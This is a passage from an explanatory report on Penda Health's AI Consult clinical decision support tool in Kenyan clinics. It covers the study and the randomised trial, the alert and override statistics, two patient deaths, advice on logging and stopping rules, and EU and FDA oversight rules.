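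OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, employed several of the paper's authors, selected the physician reviewers and took part in the analysis and reporting. Hiding the groups from the reviewers limits bias, but a result this favourable to the supplier needed independent confirmation.

### Red alerts left unresolved

Penda mainly measured use by the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the record was still red. For comparison, Penda also ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians without access. At the start, both groups left 35 to 40 per cent of visits in red, so showing the alerts made almost no difference.

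Penda then sped up the software, which had slowed down under heavy use, and made the alerts more reliable. It appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians who ignored alerts, and told each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. It also encouraged clinicians to type their notes during the visit, because some had been typing them after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. The share left in red fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among those without it.

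The reduction in treatment errors grew from a non-significant 4 per cent in the first month to 13 per cent in the main period. Korom and colleagues credit the support for clinicians, but the technical repairs came at about the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. The average also hides the fact that the clinicians who left the most visits in red got worse towards the end.

Ranking clinicians on this measure gives them a reason to follow the software even when it is wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Switching to tablets would have improved the clinician's score but harmed the patient.

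The reviewing physicians found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits where the treatment plan was left red, 54 per cent where it was left yellow and 34 per cent where it was left green. About a third of the unresolved red alerts on treatment may therefore have been false alarms, and a green tick did not reliably mean that the treatment was correct. For decisions about tests, the error rate was about 30 per cent whatever the colour, so those alerts gave clinicians almost no useful information.

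### Two deaths

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them in the AI group. One patient died in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after seeing a clinician without access to AI Consult. The tool was running silently and had produced several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them.

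During the first month, an infant in the AI group with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because at that point the alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not recording acknowledgements.

The reviewers judged that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. They found no case in which the AI's advice created a new danger. Two deaths cannot show whether the tool affects mortality, but they reveal two gaps in monitoring. A system needs to record whether each alert reached the user. Before running an assistant silently on current patients, a hospital should also decide whether a duty doctor will see the most serious alerts, even if showing them makes the comparison less clean.

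### The randomised trial

A trial of almost the same tool, funded independently by the Gates Foundation, began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

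The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Failure included a return with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

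The crude odds ratio, which compares these totals directly, is (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560), or 1.08. On this measure, patients did slightly worse with the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests they did better.

The two can point in opposite directions because the adjusted figure allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians. In simplified form, the model is:

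log odds of failure = baseline + effect of the tool + effect of the clinic + effect of the clinician

The mix of clinics differed between the two groups. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the AI tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If more of the AI group's patients came from clinics where treatment fails more often, the combined totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

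| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk clinic | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Higher-risk clinic | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool than without it. This is because half of the patients for whom it is used attend the higher-risk clinic, compared with a quarter of the other patients.

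Neither figure from the trial shows a benefit. The crude figure was worse with the tool, and the adjusted one is compatible with anything from 45 per cent lower odds of failure to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment is also based on only 196 failures, about two per clinician. Michigan Public reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", but that is the fall in the adjusted odds, and the actual number of failures was higher with the tool.

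The trial's designers had planned for a fall in failures from 2 to 1 per cent, so it could reliably detect only a large effect. Detecting a 23 per cent reduction would take about 39,000 patients under the same assumptions, before allowing for dropouts. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect an effect on rarer events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

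The evidence on safety has similar limits. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 27 hospital admissions and six deaths to AI Consult. But with no attributed events among 4,693 patients, the true rate of such harm could be as high as about one in 1,560 (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 ÷ 4,693). At that rate, about 250 patients would be seriously harmed over Penda's 400,000 visits a year.

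### Better decisions without better outcomes

The trial did confirm that the notes improved. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated both diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group, where the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for each.

One reason this did not measurably improve outcomes may be that most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. About 98 per cent of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, even though reviewers in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of visits. Many of those errors must do no harm within two weeks. Some, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, could do harm later, but a 14-day trial would miss it.

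The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, which would impress a reviewer even if the patient's treatment stayed the same. The trial found no significant difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure or started treatment for it. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, which suggests that some prescriptions did change. A hospital measuring care should therefore check the treatment patients received as well as the notes.

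Another possibility is that the comparison group had already learned from the tool. In the earlier study, the share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians with access to the tool, so they seemed to be avoiding mistakes before any alert appeared. Some of them probably moved into the trial's comparison group a few days later and kept those habits.

Clinicians also left much of the advice unused, which limits how much harm the safeguard can prevent. The trial offered no extra incentives to follow the advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered only 284 of the 1,000 responses justified, so by their judgement at least 521 of the 805 decisions not to follow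 the advice fully were unjustified.

### What the studies say about trust

Neither study measured whether clinicians' trust matched the tool's reliability. In Korom and colleagues' survey, all the respondents with access said the tool improved the care they gave, but only 36 of the 57 clinicians replied. In Obong'o and colleagues' interviews about the first version, clinicians said their early scepticism faded with training and experience. They lost confidence when the tool recommended drugs or tests unavailable locally.

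Users' ratings were a poor guide to safety. Clinicians rated 31 per cent of the first version's responses, and 99.5 per cent of those ratings were positive. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from an overlapping period. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8 per cent), and in 67 of those the clinician had at least partly adopted it.

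That is 58 per cent of the harmful advice. The tool helped reduce a risk in only 118 (22 per cent) of the 547 visits in which the clinician's first notes raised a safety concern. The researchers conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. But the comparison may be unfair, because most of the advice that reviewers rated as a major concern involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician could "adopt" that advice by doing nothing, whereas helpful advice required a change.

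Evidence about patients' trust is weaker still. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, one of the trial's authors says that AI can work safely in clinics "without undermining patient trust". Patients in both groups were equally satisfied. But they did not know whether their clinician had the tool and never saw its screen, so their answers cannot show how they would feel about a clinician who openly used AI.

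### What to log

A hospital that deploys an assistant should be able to reconstruct what happened after each alert. Penda's experience and the earlier experiments suggest keeping the following records.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| When the system produced the alert, displayed it and received an acknowledgement | Alerts that came late or never appeared |
| The user's decision before and after the alert | Alerts heeded |
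| The reason for each override, and an expert's later verdict | Overrides that proved right |
| Time from the alert to the user's action | Responses that came too late to help |
| Each switch-off, its length and the alerts just before it | Interruptions that drive users away |
| Expert review of a random sample of cases with no alert | Misses |
| The version of the model, instructions and threshold | Which change caused a shift in the results |

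Experts should review accepted advice as well as overrides, since users also accept bad advice. They should judge each decision on what the user could have known at the time, without seeing the outcome, because a patient may recover after a wrong override or deteriorate after a right one.

### Reading a falling response rate

A falling response rate does not by itself show that users have lost trust. The rate depends on how many alerts are correct as well as on how users treat them:

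response rate = share correct × response to correct alerts + share wrong × response to wrong alerts

Suppose 80 per cent of an assistant's alerts are correct, and users act on 85 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. The response rate is 70 per cent. Either of two changes could reduce it to about 48 per cent:

only half of the alerts are correct: 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 48%

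users respond to fewer correct alerts: 0.8 × 57% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 48%

In the first case, users are as good as before at telling correct alerts from wrong ones, so coaching them to comply more would do harm. In the second, they are missing warnings they used to heed, perhaps because of alert fatigue, and the hospital should find out why.

Even a drop in the share of correct alerts can have a good cause. Suppose the assistant used to give 80 correct alerts and 20 wrong ones a week, and users have since learned to avoid 60 of the mistakes that triggered correct alerts. Now 20 correct and 20 wrong alerts remain, so the response rate falls to 48 per cent, although the assistant is no worse and patients are safer. The hospital would see the difference in the total number of alerts, which has fallen from 100 to 40 a week.

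### When a high override rate is good news

A hypothetical assistant warns nurses when a patient's breathing may be failing. A missed case could be fatal and a check takes a few seconds, so the hospital has chosen a low threshold for alerts. Two wards each receive 200 alerts a month, of which 20 are correct.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts heeded | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False alarms overridden | 177 of 180 | 92 of 180 |
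| Override rate | 89% | 50% |

Ward A's nurses override almost nine in ten alerts, but they check the patient first and are nearly always right. Ward B's nurses override fewer alerts, but they ignore eight patients in danger and act on 88 false alarms. A manager who rewarded low override rates would favor Ward B, even though its nurses judge alerts less accurately.

The high rate reflects well on the nurses on Ward A but not on the alerts, which still led them to make 180 needless checks a month. A reviewer who sampled 50 of the ward's 178 overrides would have only a 28 per cent chance of finding the one wrong override, so the hospital should review every override of alerts this serious.

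### When to retune and when to stop

A hospital should retune an assistant when too few of its alerts are correct to justify the interruptions, or when many come too early or too late to be useful. It should also check the settings whenever guidelines, available drugs or the model itself change. Suppliers often update language models, so the assistant's behaviour can shift even if the hospital changes nothing. The new settings should run silently beside the old ones and then go through a joint test with users. Changing one thing at a time makes it possible to tell what worked. Penda introduced repairs and coaching together, so their effects could not be separated.

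Low use is not always a reason to stop a project. After the first month, AI Consult had barely changed how many visits ended with a red alert, and a strict stopping rule might have shut it down. Penda checked the ignored alerts, found that most were sound, and worked on how they were delivered and used. The check was necessary because coaching clinicians to follow alerts that were mostly wrong would have been dangerous.

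The case for stopping depends on whether the tool did more harm than good. In the safety review of the first version, clinicians adopted 67 pieces of harmful advice and the tool helped reduce 118 risks. The tool would have done more harm than good if the average piece of harmful advice caused more than about 1.8 times (118 ÷ 67) as much damage as the average risk reduction prevented. The true break-even point is probably higher, because some of the harmful advice only endorsed mistakes clinicians had already made.

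The hospital should set its stopping rules before launch. Suppose it will tolerate one potentially serious error caused by the assistant per 1,000 visits, and has 3,000 visits a month. At that rate, it would expect three such errors a month and would see eight or more in only about 1 per cent of months. Eight in a month is therefore a reasonable trigger for suspending the assistant. With monthly checks, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance of suspending an acceptable system within a year, so a suspension should lead to an investigation rather than automatic removal.

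The same rule is slow to detect a moderate problem. If the error rate doubled, errors would reach eight in only about one month in four, so the hospital should also track the total over several months. If advice from the assistant appears to have caused a death or serious injury, the hospital should switch off the function involved, whatever the monthly count, until it understands why. If alerts stop appearing, it should tell users at once, because they may take the silence to mean that all is well.

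Someone independent of the tool needs the authority to stop it. In the randomised trial, a separate safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the tool. Staff had to report serious events to the board within 48 hours. An ordinary deployment has no such board unless the hospital appoints one. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that long reliance on the tool could erode staff's skills, so staff need to stay able to work without it.

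### What European and US rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice failures, guard against automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

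These duties did not yet apply in December 2026 because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, had postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Models lawfully on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. A hospital or supplier planning a major retuning after that date should check whether the change would bring the system under the Act.

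The US FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support, issued in January 2026, is already in effect, but it is not binding and sets no compliance date. It covers which software counts as a medical device, not how a hospital should monitor it. According to the National Law Review (2026), software that is to avoid device regulation should let clinicians review the basis for its advice, use ordinary clinical information rather than medical images or signals, and offer options rather than commands.

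The 2026 version is more lenient towards software that gives only one recommendation. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate, but this exception does not cover software that predicts a time-critical event. A tool like AI Consult might or might not qualify. It reads typed notes and gives reasons, but an alert that an infant needs oxygen leaves little time to review those reasons.

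Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Agweyu and colleagues argue in their safety review that continuous monitoring after launch should be standard practice, but they doubt developers and clinics will take on the extra work unless regulators require it.
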